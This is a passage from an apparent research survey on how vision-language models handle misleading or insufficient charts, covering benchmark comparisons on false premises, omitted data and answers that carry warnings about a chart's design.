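| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51 | 70 | 19 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 42 | 26 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini did best of the 15 models on questions that fit the chart, but it rarely objected to a false premise. Qwen2.5-VL-72B handled missing information well but false premises badly, which again suggests that noticing that information is missing and checking a premise are different skills.

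Rejecting false premises and resisting misleading designs may still have something in common. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on contradictory questions and was also among the hardest models to mislead in VisDeception. GPT-4o, the only other model in both sets of results, did much worse on both, scoring 7% on the contradictory questions. Checking the chart's values before answering could explain both results, but two models are too few to establish a link.

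### Charts that are both misleading and insufficient

Whether a chart is only misleading or makes a question unanswerable depends on how exact an answer the user wants. Suppose the tick labels on the two-bar chart are blurred, so that each value could be off by 1 in either direction. A is then between 49 and 51 and B between 54 and 56, so B is between about 6% and 14% larger. A viewer can still tell that B is not more than 20% larger and can estimate the difference as "about 10%", but can't tell whether it is 10% or 11%. If the labels are erased completely, even "about 10%" is a guess. The nearly identical map shades in VisDeception are borderline in the same way, because a viewer may be able to rank two regions but not give their values.

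Omitted data is harder to notice than erased labels. Suppose a company's sales were 70 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 55 in 2025, and its chart shows only the last two years, on an axis from zero. The chart shows that sales rose from 2024 to 2025, which makes it easy to assume they are at a record high, but it doesn't have enough data to establish that. A check for design faults would find nothing wrong with the axis, and a perfect table extracted from the chart would have the same two values. The model has to notice that a record high depends on years the chart leaves out.

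A question can also repeat the chart's false impression. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 50 in 2024 and 55 in 2025, with an axis that starts at 40, and someone asks, "Why did sales soar?" A good reply would be: "Sales rose by 10%, from 50 to 55. The axis starts at 40, which makes the rise look bigger. The chart doesn't show why sales rose." This reply corrects the impression and abstains on the cause. Whether 10% counts as soaring depends on the business, so the reply gives the figure instead of denying the premise outright.

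If sales rose from 20 to 80 but an inverted axis makes the line slope down, someone may ask why sales fell. That premise is plainly false, but a check that relies on the same slope will confirm it. The system needs to read the values from the axis first, test the premise against them, and only then decide whether the chart shows a cause. That order follows from the example, but no result described here tests it.

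Wang and colleagues' contradictory questions are the closest measured case. Their premises conflict with the chart, so a model can find the error by reading the chart carefully, but most models missed most of these errors. When a misleading design supports the question's false premise, the chart provides even less evidence against it, and models would probably make more errors.

### An answer with a warning

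Giving the best available answer with a warning about the chart might serve for both problems. This works well for the first of the four questions, where "B is 10% larger, but the axis starts at 40, so the gap looks bigger" gives the user the number and explains why it doesn't match the picture. It can also work when evidence is missing, if the warning is part of the answer, as in "If the axis starts at zero, B is 50% larger, but the chart has no tick labels to confirm that." This reply gives the user more information than ABSTAIN does, without claiming more than the chart supports.

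Adding a warning to a wrong answer doesn't correct it. "B is 50% larger, but the axis is truncated" still gives the user the wrong number. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake when it identified an inverted axis but still followed the slope. Mahbub and colleagues' remedy includes an optional "visual_warnings" field, which comes close to an answer with a warning. However, the first agent writes this field for the second agent, and the Deception Score depends only on which option the second agent picks.

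Some questions have no best answer that a warning could accompany, and the user mainly needs to know that the evidence is missing. "C is 60, but the chart may not show C" invents a value, which no caveat justifies. "B rose because of strong demand, though the chart doesn't show this" is little better, since the user may remember the reason and forget the caveat.

Users who saw as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 raised on sound charts would probably start ignoring its warnings, even the correct ones. A warning that states a checkable fact, such as "the axis starts at 40", is safer than a label like "misleading", because the user can look at the axis and judge whether it matters.

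An answer with a warning is therefore a good format for many replies, but the system must still read the values correctly, or it may say 50% when the answer is 10%. It must also judge whether the chart supports any answer at all, or it may make up a value for C.
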